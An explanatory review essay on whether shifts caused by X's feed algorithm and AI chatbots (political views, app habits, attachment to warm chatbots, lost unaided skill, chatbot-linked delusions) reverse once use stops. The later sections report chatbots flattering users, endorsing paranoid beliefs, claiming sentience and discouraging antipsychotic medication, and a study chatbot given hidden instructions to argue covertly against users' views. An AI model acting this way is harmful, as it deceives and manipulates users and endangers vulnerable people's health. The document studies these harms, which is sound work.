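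Seven weeks may also be too short for people to change back. The GPT-4o conversations about British policies lost about 60% of their effect in a month. If the algorithm had moved its regular users by 0.12 standard deviations and this effect faded at the same rate after they switched it off, they should have moved back by about 0.10 in seven weeks. The p-value for switching off implies a confidence interval from 0.03 in the liberal direction to 0.06 in the conservative one, which is hard to reconcile with such rapid fading. But with a half-life of five months, people would have moved back by less than 0.03, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a permanent change from one that mostly disappears within a year or two.

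When T-invariant asked whether the shift might weaken over several months or a year, Zhuravskaya replied, "We cannot claim how long the effect lasts," though she thought it clearly persisted during the study. Widmer told Dolan that the researchers had expected the algorithm to have some effect on attitudes, but were surprised that it was so one-directional.

The four outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all considered the research rigorous. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought the idea that the effect persists was probably the study's most important contribution, but warned that personality or stronger political leanings might explain both which feed people chose and how they reacted to it. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid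 pointed out nobody knows whether the effect grows or weakens in the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, saw the conservative direction as a by-product of ranking posts by engagement, and expected the same method could favour other views elsewhere.

The algorithm has also changed since 2023. Elon Musk, X's owner, says it is now "purely" AI-led and runs on the chatbot Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find that X's algorithm can push users to lean more conservative*, so the size and direction of the effect could be different today. The ratchet would still work as long as the algorithm recommends accounts and people can follow them.

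### Resetting the follows

If followed accounts sustain the change, undoing it means changing the follow list as well as the feed setting. People rarely unfollow accounts on their own. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) tracked about a million followers of some 5,000 accounts that spread health misinformation on Twitter, and found that only 0.52% of these follows ended each month. At that rate, less than 1% would end in seven weeks, and half would end in about 11 years. Follows of political activists may be less stable, but most are unlikely to end within a summer.

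Encouraging people to add better sources doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 28,582 X users who followed inaccurate sources. Advertisements urging them to follow accurate ones didn't change whom they followed.

Paying people to unfollow accounts has worked better. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, on following and unfollowing these influencers. Paying users to unfollow them improved feelings towards the other party by 23.5% relative to a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Users were also more satisfied with their feeds and didn't use the platform any less. Like the algorithm's influence, the effect may have lasted because people tend to leave their follow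 lists as they are. This is encouraging evidence for resetting follows, but the improvement was in feelings towards the other party, on which the X algorithm had no measurable effect. Nobody has shown that a reset would return views on Trump or Ukraine to where they were.

Changing which posts people see can also change how they feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment in which 1,256 X users saw more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Either change moved feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Unlike in the test of X's own algorithm, both directions had an effect, perhaps because the researchers directly changed how much of this content people saw.

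A Facebook experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 election. This changed which sources people saw much more directly than a chronological feed does, yet it had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Perhaps those sources had never had much influence, or perhaps the remaining two-thirds was enough to sustain their influence. A third possibility is that people's views no longer depended on what they saw, in which case resetting their follows would do little.

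A reset would also undo people's own choices. The participants chose to follow conservative activists, and some would presumably follow them again. A platform could instead list the accounts that a user first found through its recommendations and ask which ones to keep. This would show users the algorithm's influence and let them decide whether it was unwelcome.

### Leaving the platform

Deactivating an account removes both the algorithm and the followed accounts. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018, political polarisation fell, according to Gauthier and colleagues. In another experiment during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the researchers' preregistered threshold for significance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that losing the followed accounts is why leaving can have political effects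 when switching off the algorithm doesn't.

However, people who leave Facebook also see less political news, argue with fewer strangers and have more free time. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, found that people who deactivated Facebook felt slightly better, as in earlier experiments. Pooling the studies gave an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations. The French study also confirmed earlier findings that people know less about the news without Facebook. Someone might therefore become less polarised because they know less about the latest dispute, while still holding every view that Facebook gave them. They could become as polarised as before when they log back in.

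The effects therefore depended on what the researchers removed. Without the algorithm, people on Facebook and Instagram spent less time there and saw different posts, but their political attitudes didn't change. On X, neither people's political attitudes nor the accounts they followed changed. Some attitudes did change when people unfollowed hyperpartisan accounts or left Facebook, but these experiments measured different attitudes on different platforms, and none first recorded what the platform had changed.

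These experiments also changed the feeds of individuals while most other users kept the algorithm, so the people whom participants followed still had reason to write posts that the algorithm would promote. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) looks at the debate as a whole and estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make it less segregated. Switching the algorithm off for everyone might therefore reverse changes that no experiment on separate individuals could detect.

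## Habits, attachment and unaided judgement after repeated use

A follow list is an external influence that sustains a change of view, and its owner can edit it. Repeated use can also change the person. They may form a habit of opening the app, grow attached to a chatbot, or lose practice at working things out alone. Researchers have to keep measuring for some time after people stop using the app or chatbot to learn whether these changes reverse, and few have done so.

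### How habits form and why they return

A habit usually begins as a deliberate act with a reward. Someone bored at a bus stop opens an app and finds something funny. After enough repetitions, being at the bus stop makes them reach for the phone, whether or not they expect to be amused. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 people to repeat a simple behaviour every day after the same cue, such as drinking water with lunch, and to rate how automatic it felt. The behaviour typically took 66 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get, and individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days. A four-week trial of a chatbot may therefore end before most participants have fully formed a habit.

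Once a habit is strong, the reward matters little. In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema visitors either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they disliked it. When habitual popcorn eaters watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they left more of the stale popcorn.

A response weakens when the cue keeps appearing without the reward, which psychologists call extinction. Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, has shown that extinction mostly adds new learning and leaves the old learning in place. In one experiment, he and his colleagues taught rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then moved them to a second chamber where the lever produced nothing. The rats gradually stopped pressing. Back in the first chamber they pressed again, although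 the lever still produced nothing. They had apparently learned only that the lever didn't work in the second chamber.

This resembles the retrieval account of corrected beliefs, in which people store both a false claim and its retraction. It also means that the setting in which researchers test for a habit matters as much as the timing. Someone who stops using a companion app during a month abroad may seem to have lost the habit, then start using it again on their first evening home.

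### When the payments stop

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people return to their old phone habits after several weeks of lighter use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group spent 56 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group, a 39% reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

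So about two-thirds of the reduction disappeared as soon as the money did, and the rest shrank more slowly. Allcott and colleagues interpret the slow part as a weakened habit. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion, it would halve about every four and a half weeks:

$$\text{half-life} = 3 \text{ weeks} \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(19/12)} \approx 4.5 \text{ weeks}.$$

Another twelve weeks later, the difference would be about 2 minutes a day. Two measurements can't rule out a small lasting reduction, for the same reason that a single follow-up can't rule out that an attitude change stops fading before it reaches zero. But most of the old behaviour could clearly still return after three weeks of lighter use.

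Economists use "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, to mean any case where using something today raises demand for it tomorrow. That could happen because the bus stop has become a cue to use an app, or because a person who posts today has replies to read tomorrow. The apps also stayed as enjoyable as before throughout the experiment, so this was not extinction in Bouton's sense, and some people may have gone back to the apps simply because they liked them.

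The participants' predictions of their own use after the payments largely matched what happened. Someone who expects to be paid for using an app less next month has a reason to start weakening the habit now. But in the three weeks between the announcement and the first payments, participants cut their use by only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for a person who takes the habit fully into account. Knowing about a habit evidently did little to make people act on that knowledge, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will revise their habits unaided.

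People did better with a tool that let them set daily time limits and blocked each app once its time was up. Another randomly assigned group, which had this tool, used the apps 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks, and the effect faded only slightly. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. The limits stayed available the whole time, so we can't tell from this result what people would do after losing them.

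Allcott, Gentzkow and Song discuss the same experiment in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). They point out that habit formation alone need not make people worse off, since it can reflect learning or investment. They estimate that people would use the apps 31% less without self-control problems. They also warn that the data come from adult volunteers in 2020, before short videos became so common.

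### When people stop using a chatbot

A few weeks of daily chats with a chatbot don't necessarily create a lasting habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, only 22% of the chatbot group had continued at all, compared with 62% of the game players.

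This is reassuring about casual users, but less so about people who seek out a companion. The researchers paid participants and gave them bonuses for chatting on more days, so many may have had no reason to continue once the money stopped. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because a new puzzle every morning is a strong cue to play. The follow-up measured whether people still used the chatbot, not whether they missed it.

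In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people who already use AI heavily stop using it. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot.

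Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. This is a rare example of a change that outlasted the withdrawal of AI. It suggests that two weeks without AI may start something, such as a habit of asking a colleague, that continues after people can use AI again.

The evidence for this is thin. At the follow-up, people who had stopped for two weeks reported using AI much less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The records may have been too noisy to reveal a real reduction. People who had just been paid to give up AI may also have wanted to believe they had cut down, and the same wish could have biased their answers about loneliness. About 26% of the control group had dropped out by the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the others, although adjusting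 for this gave similar estimates for that date.

Like trials that switch off a feed, this kind of trial detects only the part of AI's effect that disappears when people stop using it. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer. This might mean that long use had affected them more, but it at least suggests that the effect could still be reduced after long use.

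People who describe themselves as hooked on chatbots report more trouble stopping. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of users' own reports, one person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop. For people absorbed in role-play stories, hobbies and other outlets seemed to work better than deleting the app. A plausible reason, based on learning research, is that deleting the app doesn't remove the dull evenings that prompted people to open it, whereas a hobby gives them something else to do then. These reports can't show how often either approach works.

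### Liking and wanting

People may return to a chatbot out of habit, but also because they want its company. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it out. People usually want what they like, but wanting and liking can separate, most severely in addiction, when a person craves a drug they hardly enjoy any more.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether this can happen with AI companionship. Across two trials, 2,028 British adults signed up for four weeks of weekday chats and 1,506 for a single conversation. The researchers varied the warmth of the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model behave more like a would-be friend, and subtracting it made the model cooler. They used five settings, from −1 to +1. Unlike an instruction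 in a prompt, the vector kept working when a simulated user asked the model to change its manner. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, slightly warmer than the unaltered Llama.

To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after every chat to rate how engaging and likeable the model was, from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they asked participants each Friday how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers call separation distress.

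In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth session the advantage was only 4 points. It would be easy to conclude that people tired of the warm models, but that is only half of what happened. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. Over 19 intervals between sessions,

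$$\underbrace{19 \times 0.17}_{\text{warm models fall}} + \underbrace{19 \times 0.19}_{\text{cool models rise}} \approx 3.2 + 3.6 = 6.8 \text{ points},$$

which accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. People got used to the charm of one kind of model and came to appreciate the plainness of the other.

Separation distress averaged 6.0 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the warmer ones, while people felt less and less that the AI understood them. As described earlier, people with warm models had a stronger wish for future AI companionship at the end of the month, by 5.8 points. That figure is a gap between the groups after adjusting for what people wanted at the start, so it doesn't show how much anyone's wish grew. Talking about emotional subjects instead of British policy had a somewhat larger effect, 7.5 points.

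The moderately warm setting, +0.5, produced the strongest attachment and wish for future companionship, while the warmest setting put some people off. Four weeks with a warm model brought no detectable improvement in loneliness, mood disorders or general wellbeing.

The rise in separation distress came mainly from the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" had meant only a break until Monday. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the permanence of the separation rather than stronger attachment. Participants could also choose to say goodbye to the AI before its servers shut down, and 44% did, although it took extra time for no extra pay.

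### One more person in 23

Averages across participants can't show whether liking and wanting diverge within the same person. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted one trend to each participant's liking ratings and another to their wanting ratings, then grouped participants by the directions of the two trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

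The researchers see signs of dependency forming in the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cool one, and one more for every 11 who had emotional chats with a warm model instead of policy chats with a cool one.

The first of these figures implies that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern and about 21% of people with cool ones. People seem unlikely to become addicted to a curt chatbot that debates housing policy, so the pattern probably had some other cause in most of the 23%. One possible cause is that the question had a sadder meaning in the last week, which would push many people's trend for wanting upwards regardless of how they felt about the AI. The classification also depends only on direction, so a trend that barely rises counts the same as a steep one. The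 difference between warm and cool models is better evidence than the 23%, since both groups faced the same question in the same week.

### After the last conversation

The final measurement in the daily trial came in the last session, so it is unknown how long participants' sadness lasted, whether their wish for an AI companion faded, or whether any of them went on to download one. The data show that a month of warm conversation can create this wish, but not that it is hard to undo.

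A month after a single conversation, there was no significant effect on the wish (1.3 points, p = 0.51). This doesn't show how quickly such a wish fades once a person has it, because the researchers hadn't asked those participants about it on the day of the conversation.

A follow-up of the daily group is still possible. The researchers assigned the warm and cool models at random, and everyone received the same explanation of the study at the end, so a difference between the groups today would still be due to the chatbots. If 69% of the participants came back, as in the ten-month study of political persuasion, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The survey would then have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if roughly three-quarters of the original 5.8 points remained, and it could easily miss a smaller effect.

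Even if wanting returned fully to its starting level, the change might not have been undone. If wanting behaves like the responses in Bouton's experiments, it could be low on an ordinary afternoon and come back on a lonely evening, or when a friendly chatbot sends a message. A good follow-up would also offer people a new conversation with a warm model and measure how quickly the wanting returned. If it came back faster than it had first developed, some of the original change had survived the months in between. Some users of commercial companions have reported grief when a service closed, but they had chosen their companions and often kept them for much longer than four weeks.

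### Giving up sooner

Repeated use could also affect whether people can revise their views unaided, because revising them takes skill and the patience to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested both in three experiments with 1,222 Americans, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Skipping is a reasonable measure of giving up here, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

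This comparison was biased against the AI group, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers from GPT-5. The second experiment based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank, with people who had used the AI solving 71% of problems and those who had not solving 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI answered 76% of questions correctly, against 89% for those who had not, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

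The harm seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But some of the gap between the hint and answer groups probably reflects who they were rather than how they used the AI. People who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, far more than the control group. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their fractions, so better or more motivated participants must have chosen to work alone. The hint and answer groups had similar scores on the opening test, but it had only three easy questions, so it doesn't rule out a difference between them.

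Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, which makes unaided work feel slower and harder than it did before. This effect could fade within an hour or so, or build up over years. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because all the tests took place within minutes of participants losing access to the AI.

People can skip reconsidering a belief with no immediate penalty, just as they could skip the final three fraction problems. A person who gives up slightly sooner might keep a belief they were capable of recognising as false.

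### A short lapse or a lasting loss

Detecting false news is closer to revising one's beliefs than solving fractions is. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the month-long study in which 67 people discussed news items with a chatbot. When people had misjudged an item, they corrected their answer in 81% of the conversations. The 15.3-point decline in unaided accuracy, however, was measured on new items that people judged immediately after talking with the AI. Nearly all of the decline occurred because people increasingly failed to spot fake items, while their accuracy on real ones held steady.

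Each session also began with an unaided test, about two weeks after people had last used the chatbot in the study. Accuracy on these tests was only 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of some recovery between sessions, and suspect that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI caused part of the larger drop.

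The data barely support that explanation, though it may well be right. The confidence interval for the 6.8-point loss runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, which includes both no recovery and complete recovery. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so people might have become less accurate anyway as they got bored with the study.

According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a test of lasting change would need to have people judge new claims without AI after a delay, and compare them with people who spent the practice period doing something else. Neither study meets all of these conditions.

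| Unaided test | Time since AI help | Group without AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | Minutes | Yes | 6 points lower than without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Minutes | Yes | 13 points lower than without AI |
| Rani and colleagues, end of session | Minutes | No | 15.3 points lower than four weeks earlier |
| Rani and colleagues, start of session | About two weeks | No | 6.8 points lower than four weeks earlier, not significant |

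Trattner also recommends comparing AI users with two groups, one that practises without AI and one that doesn't practise at all. If AI users do worse than the group that practised but as well as the group that didn't, they have missed a chance to learn. If they do worse than both, the AI is more likely to have done harm. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the control group had just practised a dozen fraction problems, so the AI users may have missed only that practice, which they could make up in a quarter of an hour.

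The evidence over longer periods doesn't come from randomised trials. Trattner describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which, after students adopted AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. In another study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes in those schools and clinics could have contributed to these results. Harm isn't inevitable, since an experiment on a decision-making task found no loss of skill after the AI was removed.

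The colonoscopy result is the more worrying kind, because experienced doctors presumably had the skill before they used AI. Whether the loss is reversible depends on how quickly they would regain the skill if they worked without AI for a few months. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, which fits Bouton's finding that old learning tends to survive. But relearning takes practice, and if unaided work starts to feel harder, people may choose it less often and rely more on the AI.

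## Evidence from ordinary use and from individual cases

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with an AI and often chose the subject. On their own, people mostly ask chatbots for help with things like work, money or code, and few would spend 15 minutes hearing arguments for a policy such as a rent cap. How much there is to undo depends on how much this ordinary use changes people's beliefs and preferences, and on which people it affects.

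### AI against expert persuaders

The study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues shows how persuasive an AI can be once it has someone's attention. The 56 debaters who competed against it had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The models also moved attitudes by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of conversations. In the fundraising experiment, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, less than a third of the AI's increase.

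The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words at a time and made it take a minute and a half to reply, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

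The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can give someone who keeps reading. Participants read for a median of 14 minutes, but they were being paid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, then tested whether that would still be true if people could talk about whatever they liked.

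The researchers built a chatbot app with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the ordinary version. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

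Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 votes in 100. The hidden arguments would have shifted about 1 in 100, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

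One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the hidden instructions had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen, but by the end 40% had still seen nothing. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share estimates the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

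$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many people had read the hidden arguments days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded like those of the GPT-4o conversations about British policies, about 40% would remain after a month, or 0.14 standard deviations. That would be about four times the effect of the hidden arguments, instead of ten. The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded during the experiment. The hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099 among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the past week. This is only suggestive, because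 people with recent openings may have differed in other ways. But the effect also fell in a secondary experiment, in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a biased chatbot, from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks.

The effect of the hidden arguments didn't seem to build up over time. Weekly surveys found no growing effect, and people whose earlier chats suggested many opportunities for persuasion changed their views no more than people with few, although they had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations. But even those with the most opportunities averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who hears the same argument every day.

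Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. But they tested only one issue, one app and one set of instructions. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. A determined company, however, could train its model to be more persuasive, draw on biased sources or raise the subject more often. Pushing harder would risk putting users off, since even these restrained instructions made them rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and say they were less inclined to keep using it, both by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

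The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. Covert experiments avoid this problem but are hard to justify. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the tactics AI agents used in one such experiment, which its researchers had discontinued, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

Small effects can matter when they reach enough people. If 20 million voters used a chatbot that changed how 1 in 100 of them voted, it would change 200,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Each person's change wouldn't have to last long, because a chatbot that people still used on election day could keep renewing it. Even if the effect faded quickly after the last conversation, that would offer little protection until someone found and removed the instructions.

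### Signs of distorted belief in real conversations

An average effect close to zero can hide large changes in a few people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with no relevant content, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements to the chatbot, and that the user was handing over personal decisions and actions to it. When it rated a risk moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

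About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, found no clear cases in which someone had made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

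The false beliefs usually began as suspicions that the user already had, such as that colleagues were spying on them. The chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user treated its agreement as proof and went further. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. By contrast, people who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

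Sharma and colleagues relied on expressions of regret to identify actions that went against a person's values, but they could identify a distorted belief from what the user said or did because of it. Their count would therefore mostly miss people who sent an AI-written message and never regretted it. This difference in method at least partly explains why people seem to recognise that an action was not their own sooner than they recognise that a belief was not.

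The researchers consider their rates a lower bound, because people may recognise a mistake later and never tell the chatbot. The rates could also be too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, although several rounds of filtering make an error rate that high less likely. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether a belief lasted until the next day.

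In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Users may therefore be less likely to revise any resulting changes in their beliefs or preferences without help, since someone who is pleased with a conversation has little reason to question it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) took nearly the opposite approach, analysing 391,562 messages from the chat logs of just 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. Another AI model labelled the messages, agreeing with human readers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement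 or flattery) in more than 80%. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Since all 19 people reported harm, the study can't show how their conversations differed from those of other heavy users who weren't harmed.

### Delusions and recovery

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence, so a delusion fails the correction test by definition, at least while it lasts. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. People can recover from both, and a few published cases involving chatbots describe how.

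*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He was already ill when he began spending his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic tablets. His doctors switched him to monthly injections. They explained how chatbots come to agree with their users and pointed to the harm Noah's advice had done, but deliberately avoided debating whether Noah was right. He also deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and joined a support group. Over about three months, his conviction weakened and he began to say he was disappointed that the chatbot had misled him. Explaining where a belief came from had also helped people give up planted memories, though in this case the medication may account for most of the improvement.

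Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT told him he might be at "the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic a hospital had prescribed. Doctors detained him, gave him the antipsychotic and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks. When he later entered a private clinic, he was mildly manic and had little insight, even though the limits on chatbots were still in place. He stopped the antipsychotic there against medical advice, but recovered over the next few weeks. Shah and Morrin think the psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine were a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot.

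A recovery may also be one phase of a longer illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms disappeared within three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

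*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest relapse. A woman's delusions resolved after a hospital stay and treatment with antipsychotics. Her psychosis returned three months later, and she needed another short stay in hospital. By then she had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively. Any of these three factors, or the illness itself, could have caused the relapse.

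None of the cases is a withdrawal test. Doctors can't ethically withhold medication from a psychotic patient to see whether removing the chatbot is enough. People who recovered simply by closing the app are also unlikely to appear in a medical journal.

A larger collection of reports does include people who may never have seen a doctor. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that affected people, relatives and friends had submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them. Only 8 of the 185 accounts clearly mentioned recovery, while 30 described ongoing symptoms. The median duration of symptoms was four months in the 84 accounts that reported it.

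Eight out of 185 can't be treated as a recovery rate because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about recovery, most accounts gave no clear outcome, and the clinicians often disagreed about whether an account described recovery. The four-month figure is probably too low if it includes people whose symptoms had not ended. However, people who recovered quickly may never have contacted a support group.

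Some of the consequences can outlast the delusion. A third of the accounts mentioned the breakdown of a relationship and a sixth the loss of a job, and neither the relationship nor the job automatically returns when the delusion ends. Four relatives or friends described a suicide. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in all, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which also mentions at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

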